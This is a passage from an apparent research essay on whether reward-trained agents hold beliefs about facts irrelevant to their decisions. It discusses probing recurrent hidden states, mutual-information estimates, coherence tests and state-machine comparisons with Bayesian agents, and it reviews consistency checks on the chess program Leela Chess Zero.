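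Even for these agents, the theorems don't show that beliefs about decision-irrelevant facts will be accurate. To recover the lamp's behaviour, an investigator needs an agent competent at goals such as "have the lamp go dim at most three times in ten". If training included those goals, the lamp was relevant to the agent's decisions. An agent that wasn't trained on them might still succeed at them, and the theorem would then show that it had learned about the lamp anyway, but the theorems give no reason to expect that success. Training on a broad range of tasks leaves fewer facts irrelevant, but it doesn't change how reward affects beliefs about the facts that are still irrelevant.

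### Whether the recovered model is a belief

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A robot could pass every ten-push test by storing eleven separate answers, one for each k from 0 to 10. An investigator could estimate from those answers that the door opens with probability 0.25, even though no part of the robot represents that probability or combines it with anything else. On the behavioural definition of belief, this robot may still believe something about the door, because it acts as though the door opens on a minority of pushes. A functionalist would ask whether the same internal state also guides its other choices, such as whether to take a different route.

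The procedure can also miss knowledge the agent has. An agent with a good model but poor planning may fail at many goals, and the recovered probabilities will then be wrong. A probe of its activations might do better.

Another version of the theorem concerns the agent's own beliefs. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent has a world model, which may be false, and acts nearly optimally according to it. The same procedure then recovers that model. This version can't be evidence that the agent's beliefs are coherent, because it assumes that the agent has a single set of valid probabilities.

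The estimates also don't directly show whether an agent is coherent, because the procedure handles each transition separately and the results need not add up to 1. If an action has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then with ten attempts the best possible agent changes its bets at k = 5, 3 and 2. This gives estimates of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15, which add up to 0.85 even though the agent has made no mistake. Rescaling the estimates to add up to 1 would make every agent look coherent.

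The estimates can also hide inconsistent bets. A robot might bet on "at most 2" openings when k is 2, but on "more than 3" when k is 3, and otherwise bet correctly. No single probability of the door opening makes both bets best. The procedure of Richens and colleagues stops at k = 2, so it never reaches the contradiction. In Nayebi's sum the two mistakes cancel, and the estimate is 0.25, the same as for a robot that makes every bet correctly. Testing coherence therefore requires comparing the individual bets.

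Competence limits incoherence indirectly, because it requires fairly accurate estimates. If estimates for three mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes are each within 0.03 of the true probabilities, their sum must be within 0.09 of 1. An agent that is good at a wide range of goals involving the door will therefore give roughly coherent answers about it. This reasoning applies to the lamp only if some of the goals involve the lamp too.

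## Probing an agent's memory for facts its task does not need

None of the maze agent's choices depend on the lamp, so an investigator has to look in its memory for any beliefs about the lamp. In a recurrent network, this memory is the hidden state, a vector of activations that the network updates at every step and passes on to the next.

### The procedure and its controls

A test for beliefs about an irrelevant fact works as follows:

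1. Choose a fact that the task doesn't need, or add one to the environment. An added fact is safer, because the investigator can make it independent of everything that affects reward.
2. Train the agent on reward alone.
3. Freeze the agent and run it through many episodes, recording the hidden state and the true value of the fact at each step.
4. Fit a probe that predicts the fact from the hidden state.
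5. Measure the probe's accuracy on episodes that played no part in fitting it.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, for example, fitted probes on 250 simulated runs and tested them on 250 others.

The probe's accuracy means little by itself. If the lamp is bright on 80 percent of steps, a probe that always answers "bright" will be right 80 percent of the time. The investigator therefore needs other probes for comparison:

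- A probe that sees no hidden state shows how much guessing can achieve.
- A probe that sees only the current observation shows how much requires no memory.
- A probe of an untrained network shows how much gets into the memory without any learning.
- A probe for a fact that the task does need shows whether the method can find something the agent must know.

### Measuring memory in bits

Some researchers measure mutual information instead of a probe's accuracy. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a hidden state h and a belief state b, it is

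I(h; b) = Σ p(h, b) × log₂[ p(h, b) ÷ (p(h) × p(b)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The result is zero if the two are independent. If the treasure is equally likely to lie up or down and the memory always records which, the memory holds 1 bit about the treasure. If the record is right only 90 percent of the time, it holds 0.53 bits.

Nobody can tabulate these probabilities for a hidden state with dozens of continuous activations. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore trained a second network, T, to tell genuine pairs, in which h and b come from the same moment, from shuffled pairs, in which they don't. The estimate is

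average of T(h, b) over genuine pairs − ln( average of e^T(h, b) over shuffled pairs )

and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. With unlimited data, this can't exceed the true mutual information. In practice, Lambrechts and colleagues computed the estimate on the same 10,000 pairs that they used to train T, so overfitting could have inflated it. The T-Maze provides a check. With a corridor of 50 squares, the maze has 102 possible states before the agent turns, so a memory can hold at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits about them. The estimates for the best agents reached about 6.5.

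### What happens to useless readings during training

Lambrechts and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reward-only agents keep track of irrelevant facts. They trained value-learning agents on two tasks, the T-Maze and Mountain Hike, using five kinds of recurrent cell, the component that updates the hidden state. In Mountain Hike, an agent walks towards a summit, sees only a noisy reading of its altitude, and earns more reward the higher it is. They ran each training setup four times.

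Without any added facts, the agents' memory held more information about the belief state as their reward rose during training. In the 50-square maze, the correlation between this information and reward was 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits of it earned the maximum reward.

Only one of those bits concerns the treasure. The rest concern which of 51 squares the agent is on, which it doesn't need to know to choose its moves. It should go right from every square in the corridor, and it can see when it has reached the junction. But position does affect the expected reward, because each remaining step multiplies the treasure's value by 0.98. Position therefore affects the value but not the decision, like the floor tile that shows the treasure's worth. These agents remembered their position almost perfectly, as one would expect of agents that learn values.

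Lambrechts and colleagues then added one or four variables that affected neither rewards nor anything else in the environment. Each started near zero and changed by a random amount at each time step, and the agent received a noisy reading of it. The starting values, the changes and the noise all had a standard deviation of 1. As the agents trained, their memory held more information about the original variables and less about the added ones. Both trends continued long after the agents had found the best policy.

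This happened with most kinds of cell in the T-Maze and with all five in Mountain Hike. The exception in the T-Maze was the bistable recurrent cell, which is designed to hold memories for a long time. The information it held about the added variables didn't fall, even when there was only one such variable. When there were four, it also never gained information about the maze, and its reward stayed low.

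With four added variables, the memories of agents with a standard cell still held more information about those variables than about the maze. This doesn't show that the agents gave them priority, because there are at most 6.67 bits to know about the maze, while the added variables are random walks, which have no such limit. After 25 steps, each walk has a variance of 26. Even a crude record, which stored the best estimate of each walk with an error variance of 1, would hold about 2.4 bits per walk, or 9.4 bits for all four, more than a perfect record of the maze.

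The fall is hard to interpret because the amount to remember about the walks also changes during training. An agent that knows the way finishes the maze in about 51 steps, whereas an untrained one can wander until the 150-step limit. A walk's typical distance from zero is about 7 after 50 steps and 12 after 150, so shorter episodes leave less to remember. That could explain some of the early fall, but not the part that came after the agents had settled on the best route.

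Using the same behaviour to test every stage of training would remove this problem. Lambrechts and colleagues ran such tests for the original variables but not for the added ones. Information about the original variables rose during training even when the agent moved entirely at random, although it was lower than under the learned policy.

Garcin and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by dividing the information in a network by the information available in its observations. This helped to explain why giving the critic its own network had left the actors with more information about value. Most of the increase came from the agents going to places where the observations were more informative about value, while the share of that information the actors extracted hardly changed.

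The theory doesn't predict that agents will forget useless readings, since forgetting them earns no reward. But a useless reading can still do harm, because the value estimate and the memory use the same activations. If a lamp reading affects the estimate, it makes the estimate vary at random, and training can correct that error by keeping the reading out of memory. This would also explain why the fall continued after the policy was optimal, since training goes on correcting values when the actions are already right. The network could equally well keep the reading in a part of its memory that the value estimate ignores, so correcting the error need not remove all of the information.

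Lambrechts and colleagues expected similar results from actor-critic and policy-gradient agents but tested neither. A pure policy-gradient agent has no value estimate for the lamp readings to disturb, so training would favor ignoring the lamp only if the readings disturbed the agent's actions.

### Colours and shapes that earn no reward

The added variables were pure noise, and an agent might treat ordinary features of its surroundings differently. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) tested an agent that explores a simulated room containing objects of up to 50 shapes and 10 colours. The agent earns 1 point the first time it visits each object, and once it has visited them all, it can earn the points again. Shape and colour don't affect the reward, although the agent could use them to recognise objects it has already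 visited.

The probe was a network that started from the agent's hidden state, read a question such as "What shape is the red object?" and gave a one-word answer. Das and colleagues used errors in the answers to train only the probe. They scored the answers at the end of each episode, when the object was often out of view, so correct answers often depended on what the agent had kept in memory.

They compared a reward-only agent with two agents that also had a predictive loss. CPC|A learned to tell its real future observations from observations taken from other episodes, and SimCore learned to generate the images it would see. As a baseline, they gave another agent blank images, so its probe could guess only from the question. They also trained an agent directly on the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

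| Question | Blank images | Reward only | CPC | SimCore | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the object of a given colour | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| Colour of the object of a given shape | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Whether a given shape is present | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| Number of objects of a given shape | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| Number of objects of a given colour | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
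| Whether two numbers are equal (two versions) | 49 and 70 | 53 and 70 | 50 and 70 | 56 and 73 | 51 and 76 |
| Shape of the object near another | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| Colour of the object near another | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| All questions | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

The reward-only agent's memory was no more useful than blank images for answering questions about objects' colour, shape and which objects were near each other. Yet the agent had visited every object more than once, so it had seen what it needed to answer. Making the probe deeper improved the answers for SimCore, up to 12 layers, but never for the reward-only agent, so the failure was not due to the probe being too simple. Das and colleagues found the same ranking in a second simulated environment without changing any settings.

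SimCore remembered these facts with the same task and reward, so neither the environment nor the reward prevents an agent from remembering them. The reward-only agent lacked them because nothing in its training required them. But a predictive loss doesn't always help. CPC|A did hardly better than the reward-only agent, perhaps because an agent can distinguish its own future from another episode's without remembering individual objects.

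The reward-only agent did do better than the baseline at counting, with 34 and 38 percent against 24. Das and colleagues don't explain this. If some rooms held more objects than others, the agent may have kept a rough record of how many objects it had visited, which would help the probe predict how many were red. In that case, the probe would have found a relevant fact correlated with an irrelevant one.

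### Useful facts can be missing too

None of the questions concerned a fact the agent needed to know, so the experiment lacked a control. Without one, we cannot tell whether a fact is missing from memory because it is irrelevant or because training on reward failed to teach it.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* gives an example of such a failure. Its agents forage for food and water in a large arena, and probes could decode their position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. But these agents were also trained to predict their own position. Without that extra training signal, the probes did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. Position was useful, but reward alone hadn't taught the agents to represent it, at least not in a form a linear probe could decode.

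In other tasks, reward alone is enough. Cho, Lee and Yoon (2021), in *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification*, trained an agent to survive for as long as possible, with a reward of 1 per step. At each step the agent saw a picture of a handwritten digit, which stood for a predator, prey, rotten food or nothing, and chose to stay, run or eat. The best choice also depended on the agent's hunger and sickness, which it was told only at the start. After training, its internal estimates correlated with its true hunger at 0.98 and its true sickness at 0.95.

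The network's design made this easier. Its recurrent part had exactly two outputs, which fed into the same inputs that had received the true hunger and sickness on the first step. This gave the network a ready-made place and format for storing the two facts. A forager has no ready-made place to store its position. A probe that finds nothing about the lamp is informative only if the same kind of probe can find the treasure in the same agent.

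### What an untrained network already carries

The opposite mistake is to credit training with information that was already in the memory before training. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, showed how much difference this mistake makes. They trained recurrent networks to predict reward in tasks designed for mice. The networks took no actions, so they correspond to the half of an agent that learns values.

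In each trial, an odour came first and a reward followed 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version of the task, 10 percent of trials had no reward, so after an odour it was uncertain whether a reward was still coming. The correct belief state is a probability distribution over 25 possible states, which differ in whether a reward is coming and how much time has passed.

Hennig and colleagues looked for the weighted sums of a network's activations that came closest to the correct belief state. In trained networks with 50 units, these sums accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the belief state in the version of the task with missing rewards, and 61 percent in the other version. Before training, the figures for the same networks were 41 and 38 percent.

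Networks with only two units learned to predict reward accurately, but a readout could recover much less of the belief state from them than from larger networks. An accurate value estimate therefore didn't require a full belief state, and the larger networks carried more of it than they needed to predict reward.

Some of this extra information came from size alone, since readouts from untrained networks also improved as the networks grew. A random recurrent network responds to each input with activity that slowly fades. If the network has enough units, their responses differ enough for a readout to combine them into almost any quantity that depends on recent inputs. Hennig and colleagues found that an untrained network with suitable starting parameters could even support good value estimates when only the final readout was trained.

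Trained networks did differ from untrained ones in how their activity changed over time. If the reward hasn't come by the last possible moment, about 15 time steps after the odour, the correct belief returns to "waiting for the next odour". Trained networks returned to their resting state at about that time. The best untrained ones took around 200 steps after either an odour or a reward. Researchers have also compared whole update rules with Bayesian ones, which is a stronger test than decoding a belief at each moment.

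Networks trained on the version in which the reward always came never experienced a missing reward, so nothing in training determined how they should respond to one. When Hennig and colleagues withheld the reward, these networks varied more in how long they took to return to rest than networks trained with missing rewards did. These networks had all learned the same task and differed only in their random starting parameters and training examples. One would expect such variation if reward leaves some beliefs unconstrained, although the test involved an unfamiliar situation rather than an irrelevant fact.

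### Echoes that look like beliefs

If the agent can see the lamp, traces of recent readings in its memory may be enough for a probe to succeed. This takes little memory. In one of the random walks that Lambrechts and colleagues studied, the latest reading alone has an error variance of 1, while that of the correct belief, which combines all the readings by Bayes' rule, settles at 0.618.

Suppose the hidden state stores the last few readings separately. A linear probe can learn the best weights for combining them, reaching an error variance of 0.667 with two readings and 0.625 with three. The three-reading estimate is almost as accurate as the correct belief, even though the agent only stores the readings and the probe combines them.

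A comparison with the current observation would not reveal this, because the probe does use memory. Estimates of mutual information have the same problem, since a few stored readings carry a lot of information about the correct belief. The information about the added variables that remained after training may therefore have been leftover input that the network hadn't yet overwritten. To count as the agent's estimate, the combined value would have to be in memory already, without the probe having to work out the weights.

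### Facts that come along with other facts

A probe can also succeed because the fact being probed is correlated with something the agent needs. Suppose the lamp is bright 80 percent of the time when the treasure is up and 20 percent of the time when it is down. A probe could then guess the lamp correctly 80 percent of the time, even if the agent remembers only where the treasure is. Lambrechts and colleagues avoided this by making the added variables independent of everything else.

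When independence isn't possible, the investigator can measure how much the memory improves on predictions made from the relevant facts alone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models, calls this conditional probing. In the lamp example, a probe given the treasure's location would predict the lamp's state no better with the memory than without it.

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, used a baseline of this kind to test a theory from control engineering. In this theory, a controller's memory should track the co-state, which measures how much a small change in each part of the environment's state would change the total future cost. They trained agents with six kinds of recurrent network, ten runs for each, to bring an oscillating system to rest while seeing only part of its state. They then tried to decode the co-state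 from the agents' hidden states with a linear probe.

In networks trained on reward alone, the probe accounted for between 73 and 91 percent of the variation in the co-state. These figures alone are not strong support for the theory, because the co-state is closely related to the state itself, and a linear probe given the true state would account for about 87 percent. Only one of the six kinds of network clearly exceeded that baseline for the states it visited, and one fell well below it. When Leeftink and colleagues added a training signal that rewarded tracking the co-state, five of the six exceeded it.

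The probes also recovered the system's state from the reward-only networks, explaining 81 to 96 percent of its variation. The networks' memories therefore looked more like estimates of the state than like the specialised quantity in the theory. But both parts of the state affect the best way to control the system, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks would have tracked an irrelevant part.

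### How strong a probe should be

A weak probe may miss information that is present in a complicated form, while a strong one may compute the answer itself. For example, if a hidden state stored a compressed picture of the room, a large probe could learn to count the red objects in it even if the agent had never counted them.

One precaution is to limit what the probe can see. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Its linear probes read the activations for only a single square of the board or a three-by-three patch, so they had little scope to solve the puzzle themselves. Another precaution is to test the probe on combinations it has never seen. Das and colleagues left certain pairings, such as a blue table, out of a probe's training but included blue cars and green tables. When applied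 to SimCore, the probe still did much better than chance on the missing pairings, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers.

Comparing probes of different strengths also helps. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. Replacing linear probes with more powerful ones improved accuracy on Sudoku by less than 1 percentage point on average, so the information was already in a simple form. A large improvement would have been ambiguous, because the stronger probes could have been reading the information better or calculating it themselves.

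An agent can also change how it stores information without losing any of it. The study of simulated drones tested agents after another controller had temporarily taken over. A probe fitted on uninterrupted flights might do worse afterwards because the agent had lost information or because it now stored the information differently, so the researchers also fitted new probes to the interrupted flights. The Sokoban researchers likewise fitted new probes at each stage of training. Without new probes, an investigator could conclude that training had removed information about the lamp from the agent's memory when it had only changed how the agent stored it.

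The choice of episodes also affects the result. *ALER* (2026) includes a version of the T-Maze in which the agent passes through 20 corridors and must sometimes invert or skip the cue it saw. In the hardest version, probes recovered the original cue from the hidden state with a score of 0.98, but the turn the agent needed to make with a score of only 0.70. The second score rose to 0.87 when the researchers fitted and tested the probes on successful episodes alone. Failed episodes therefore account for part of the gap, and leaving them out would give a different picture of what the agent usually knows.

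### Whether the agent uses what a probe finds

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its probes predict when a language-model agent will need its memory but don't identify what causes the agent to act. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, probes could read the same variables from two parts of a network, but interfering with each part showed that the two parts had different functions.

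An investigator can test whether an agent uses a fact by changing that fact in its memory. A linear probe gives a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to "bright" or to "treasure up". Moving the hidden state along the treasure direction should make the maze agent turn the other way. Moving it along the lamp direction should leave the agent's turn and value estimates unchanged. If either changes, then training has accidentally linked the lamp to the task, or the probe's direction overlaps with something the agent uses. More powerful probes make this test harder because they don't provide a single direction to move along.

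## Testing whether the decoded beliefs are coherent

A probe can recover the lamp's brightness from the maze agent's memory even if the agent's credences about the lamp don't fit together. It can also make incoherent credences look coherent. Suppose an investigator fits two logistic regressions, the usual linear probes for yes/no facts, to the same recordings of the agent's memory. One estimates the chance that the lamp is bright, and the other the chance that it isn't. The correct answers are exact opposites, so the fitted weights are too, and the two estimates add up to 1 for any memory, even one that holds only random numbers.

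A coherence test is evidence about an agent only if the probe's outputs could fail it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses a probe to decode a language model's beliefs about its opponent in a game. The probe rescales its outputs to sum to 1, so they would pass a test of whether they sum to 1 even if the model's beliefs were incoherent.

### Four tests

| Test | What coherence requires | A violation |
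|---|---|---|
| Complements | Credences in "bright" and "not bright" add up to 1 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
| Conjunctions | "Bright and treasure up" is no likelier than either part | 0.5 for the pair, 0.4 for "treasure up" |
| Equivalence | Equivalent situations get equal credence | 0.7 in one maze, 0.5 in its mirror image |
| Updating | New credences follow from old ones by Bayes' rule | No change after a reliable reading |

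*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives formulas for the size of such violations. For a statement and its negation, the violation is the distance of the sum of their probabilities from 1. For equivalent questions, it is the largest gap between any two answers. Bayes' rule requires P(A | B) × P(B) to equal P(B | A) × P(A), so the violation is the square root of the difference between the two products. For example, an agent might give 0.5 to "up" and 0.5 to "bright" on their own, 0.8 to "bright" when the treasure is up, and 0.5 to "up" when the lamp is bright. The products are then 0.40 and 0.25, and the violation is √0.15, or about 0.39.

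The updating test can also track an agent's credence over time. Suppose the lamp stays bright or dim for a whole episode and each reading of it is correct 80 percent of the time. A "bright" reading is four times as likely from a bright lamp as from a dim one, so it should multiply the agent's odds of "bright" by four. A credence of 0.5 should rise to 0.8 after one "bright" reading and to 0.94 after a second.

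*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* converts decoded beliefs to log-odds, where each reading should add a fixed amount (here ln 4, or 1.39), and scores updates by correlating the decoded changes with the correct ones. Because correlation ignores scale, an agent whose log-odds always moved half as far as they should would get a perfect score, even though one reading would move its belief from 0.5 to only 0.67 instead of 0.8.

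*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses a weaker requirement called the martingale property, under which the credence an agent expects to have after new evidence must equal its current credence. At a credence of 0.5, the two readings are equally likely and should lead to 0.8 or 0.2, which average 0.5. An agent that moved to 0.8 or 0.4 would average 0.6, so it could expect its credence to rise before it saw the reading. The property is necessary for Bayesian updating but not sufficient, since an agent that never changed its credence would also have it.

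### Telling the agent's incoherence from the probe's error

When decoded credences fail one of these tests, the probe may be at fault. Random error alone can produce a violation. If each of two separately estimated credences is typically off by 0.05 and the errors are independent, their sum will typically be off by 0.07.

A probe can also make systematic errors if the model encodes some beliefs in a format the probe can't read. Herrmann and Levinstein describe language models in which the direction separating true from false statements about cities differs between positive and negative phrasings. A probe fitted to positive statements could misclassify negative ones, making the beliefs look contradictory even if the model tracks both kinds of statement correctly.

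This test also risks being circular. Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence one of their requirements for calling an internal state belief-like. They note that for the philosopher Donald Davidson, isolated "beliefs" that didn't fit together wouldn't really be beliefs. But an investigator who discards every probe with incoherent outputs will never find an incoherent agent. Herrmann and Levinstein soften the requirement by treating coherence as a matter of degree. For the question about the lamp, it seems better to choose the probe for its accuracy on new episodes and only then test coherence.

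Three controls would help to locate the fault:

- Run the same test on a program that computes exact Bayesian beliefs, after passing its numbers through a random network to make them hard to read. Any incoherence that appears must come from the probe.
- Run it on a fact that the same agent needs, such as the treasure's location.
- Refit the probe on different episodes. The agent's own contradictions should recur in the same situations, whereas random errors should move around.

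### State machine simulation

A more demanding method compares an agent's entire rule for updating its memory with Bayes' rule. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) adapted this method from theoretical computer science. It treats a recurrent network as a state machine, with a state (the network's memory), a rule for updating that state after each input, and a rule for producing an output. A program that tracks exact beliefs and acts on them as well as possible is also a state machine.

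Machine M simulates machine N if each state of N can be mapped to a state of M that produces the same output, and any input that moves N from one state to another also moves M between the corresponding states. If the two machines simulate each other, they carry out the same computation.

Neural networks rarely match exactly, so the test measures how nearly the conditions hold:

1. Feed the agent and the Bayesian program the same sequence of inputs and record their states.
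2. Train one network to translate the agent's states into Bayesian states, and another to translate in the opposite direction.
3. On new sequences, measure the state dissimilarity, the mean squared distance between the translated states and the real ones. If they match at every step, the transitions match as well.
4. Let the receiving machine act from the translated states, and measure the output dissimilarity, the difference between its results and those of the original.

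Translating the agent's memory into Bayesian states is ordinary probing with a powerful probe. Translating Bayesian states into the agent's memory and then letting it act tests whether the agent can use a memory that contains only the correct belief.

Mikulik and colleagues applied the method to 14 tasks, each 20 steps long. In ten of them, networks were trained with the logarithmic score to predict the next observation, so they weren't reward-only agents. In the other four, agents trained on reward chose repeatedly between two slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs (a two-armed bandit). When each arm pays either 0 or 1, the Bayesian program needs to store only the number of wins and losses on each arm.

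After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian programs. The translation from network to program worked well by both measures. In the translation from program to network, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably.

Low state dissimilarity was weak evidence of learning in the bandit tasks, because untrained networks often scored about as well. Hennig and colleagues also found that an untrained, random network can carry a lot of usable history. The test could also have missed beliefs about irrelevant facts, such as a belief about a lamp. Before translating, Mikulik and colleagues reduced each network's memory to between two and four directions of greatest variation. This left out 3 to 10 percent of the variation in the trained bandit agents, which could have included such beliefs.

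### Reward-only and predictive agents on six kinds of task

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) used the method to compare reward-only agents with agents that had a predictive loss. Both had a recurrent layer followed by a narrow "bottleneck" layer. Reward trained the whole network in the reward-only agents. In the predictive agents, reward trained only the part that chose actions. Their recurrent and bottleneck layers learned by predicting the next observation and reward, with a penalty on how far the encoded belief moved at each step.

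The tasks included a two-armed bandit and a dynamic version in which each arm's chance of giving a reward changes at random. In the Tiger tasks, one door hides a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen before it opens a door, for a penalty of 1. In the dynamic version, the tiger can switch doors. In the oracle bandit, one of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. An eleventh arm gives at most 1, but the size of its reward identifies the best arm. In the remaining task, the agent drives a cart to one of two goals, using noisy readings of the distance to the correct one.

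The table gives state dissimilarities for the bottleneck layer, in hundredths, for one version of each task. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Task | Agent to belief, reward only | Agent to belief, predictive | Belief to agent, reward only | Belief to agent, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
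| Dynamic Tiger | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

Both kinds of agent came close to the best possible reward in all of these versions except the oracle bandit. There, the reward-only agents learned to pull the informative arm but didn't consistently use the information it gave. They also fell short in a harder version of the dynamic Tiger task, in which listening was accurate only 70 percent of the time.

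In the dynamic bandit and both Tiger tasks shown, the correct belief was at least as easy to decode from the reward-only agents as from the predictive ones. The reward-only agents were worse only in the opposite direction, from belief to agent, where they did two to four times worse. In the other three tasks, they did worse in both directions. Near-optimal behaviour in the ordinary bandit and the cart task therefore didn't guarantee that an agent's bottleneck closely matched the belief state.

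The penalty on changes in the encoded belief doesn't fully explain the predictive agents' advantage. Without the penalty, their belief-to-agent dissimilarity in the two-armed bandit was 1.02, still far below the reward-only agents' 5.38. Prediction produced a summary with little surplus information in the bottleneck, but the recurrent layer before it still held a lot. In the same task, that layer's dissimilarity was 21.37 in the predictive agents, compared with 11.43 in the reward-only agents.

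The predictive agents did better than the reward-only agents when the task changed. Kuo and colleagues trained both on the dynamic Tiger task with listening that was 70 percent accurate, then tested them with listening that was 80 percent accurate. The predictive agents averaged −15.9 and the reward-only agents −25.6. This fits the idea that agents adapt better when their memory is closer to the belief state, but their whole training methods differed, so the result doesn't show that memory caused the gap.

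### Extra history is not a missing belief

Mikulik and colleagues explain the poor translation from belief to agent by a failure of injectivity, in which two histories lead to one state in one machine but to separate states in the other. For example, a Bayesian program reaches the same state after the coin flips heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because it records two heads and one tail each time. A network may reach a different state for each order, and no map can then turn the single Bayesian state into both of the network's states.

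In a Tiger task where the tiger stays put, an agent that hears the tiger once on each side, in either order, should return to a credence of 0.5 in "left". An agent that remembers the order stores more information than it needs, but its belief about the tiger is still coherent on this point as long as it gives "left" the same credence after both histories.

State dissimilarity can't distinguish these possibilities. The translation from agent to belief may merge the two memories even if the agent treats them differently, and the translation from belief to agent does badly whenever the memories differ, even if the agent treats them alike. Output dissimilarity is more informative. It was 0.020 for both kinds of agent in the dynamic Tiger task with 80 percent accuracy, when they acted from memories computed from the correct belief. The reward-only agents could therefore act about as well without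 their extra history. They might still have had slightly different credences after equivalent histories, because a difference that never crosses a cutoff doesn't affect reward.

The surplus history can be reconciled with the finding of Lambrechts and colleagues that information about irrelevant variables fades during training. The order of useful readings is harder to discard than the readings of a useless variable, because the network has to let useful readings into its memory and their order can come in with them. It can reduce the influence of a separate, useless input without losing anything it needs. Useless readings may also disturb the value estimate, and if the record of order doesn't, training doesn't favor suppressing it. The fading was also only partial, so both results fit an agent whose training removes what interferes with its task and puts no particular pressure on the rest.

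Mikulik, Kuo and their colleagues tested only beliefs about facts that the agents needed. Their results show that training on reward can produce something close to a Bayesian belief when the task requires one, but they don't show what happens to beliefs about facts that don't affect the agents' decisions.

### Contradictions in a chess program

An investigator can test some agents' outputs for coherence without a probe. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays chess better than any human, rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its neural network evaluates individual positions, and a search combines those evaluations as it explores possible continuations. Nobody knows the correct rating of a difficult position, but Fluri and colleagues could check whether Leela gave equivalent positions the same rating.

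They ran four tests. One used randomly generated positions without pawns or castling rights, where rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters. Another swapped the two players' positions, so that White had Black's setup and Black had White's. The other two compared the ratings before and after the only legal move, or before and after the move Leela recommended. With a search of 400 positions per rating, the percentages of cases with differences above three thresholds were:

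| Test | Positions tested | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotations and reflections | 200,000 | 20.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Colour mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

A difference of 0.05 is small, equal to 2.5 percentage points on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 100 percent. A few contradictions were much larger. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

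More search made the ratings more consistent. For recommended moves, the share of differences above 0.05 fell from 53.9 percent when Leela searched one position to 19.5 percent at 400 positions and 6.5 percent at 3,200.

Fluri and colleagues also looked for contradictions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selected the boards whose rating changed most under a half-turn, swapped pieces between them and made small random changes. With a search of 1,600 positions, the rating differed by more than 0.5 on 0.05 percent of random boards, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the boards in three runs of the algorithm. Differences above 0.05 were less common on the algorithm's boards, at about 9 percent compared with 15.0 percent of random boards.

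### What the chess results say about irrelevant facts

The pawnless positions were artificial, while the colour-mirroring test used middle-game positions from a database of real games. This difference might explain the gap between 20.2 and 0.4 percent, if training corrected errors on ordinary positions but neglected strange ones, but the tests also differed in other ways.

The board test had more chances to find a large difference, because it recorded the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections, while colour mirroring allowed only one comparison. The extra comparisons can't explain the whole gap. At least one of the seven exceeded 0.05 in 20.2 percent of positions, so the average rate per comparison is at least 20.2 ÷ 7, or 2.9 percent, which is still about seven times the rate for colour mirroring.

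The design of the input may explain much of the rest. According to a reply in *Input planes for neural network* (2020), a thread on Leela's discussion forum, the network always receives the board from White's side, and the program switches the colours when Black is to move. If so, a position and its colour-mirrored version give the network nearly the same input, and the low rate of contradictions needn't reflect anything it learned. The results for Stockfish, another leading chess program, also count against rarity as a simple explanation. Using Stockfish's neural evaluation, Fluri and colleagues found differences above 0.05 in 7.5 percent of the board tests but 25.0 percent of the colour-mirroring tests, the reverse of Leela's pattern.

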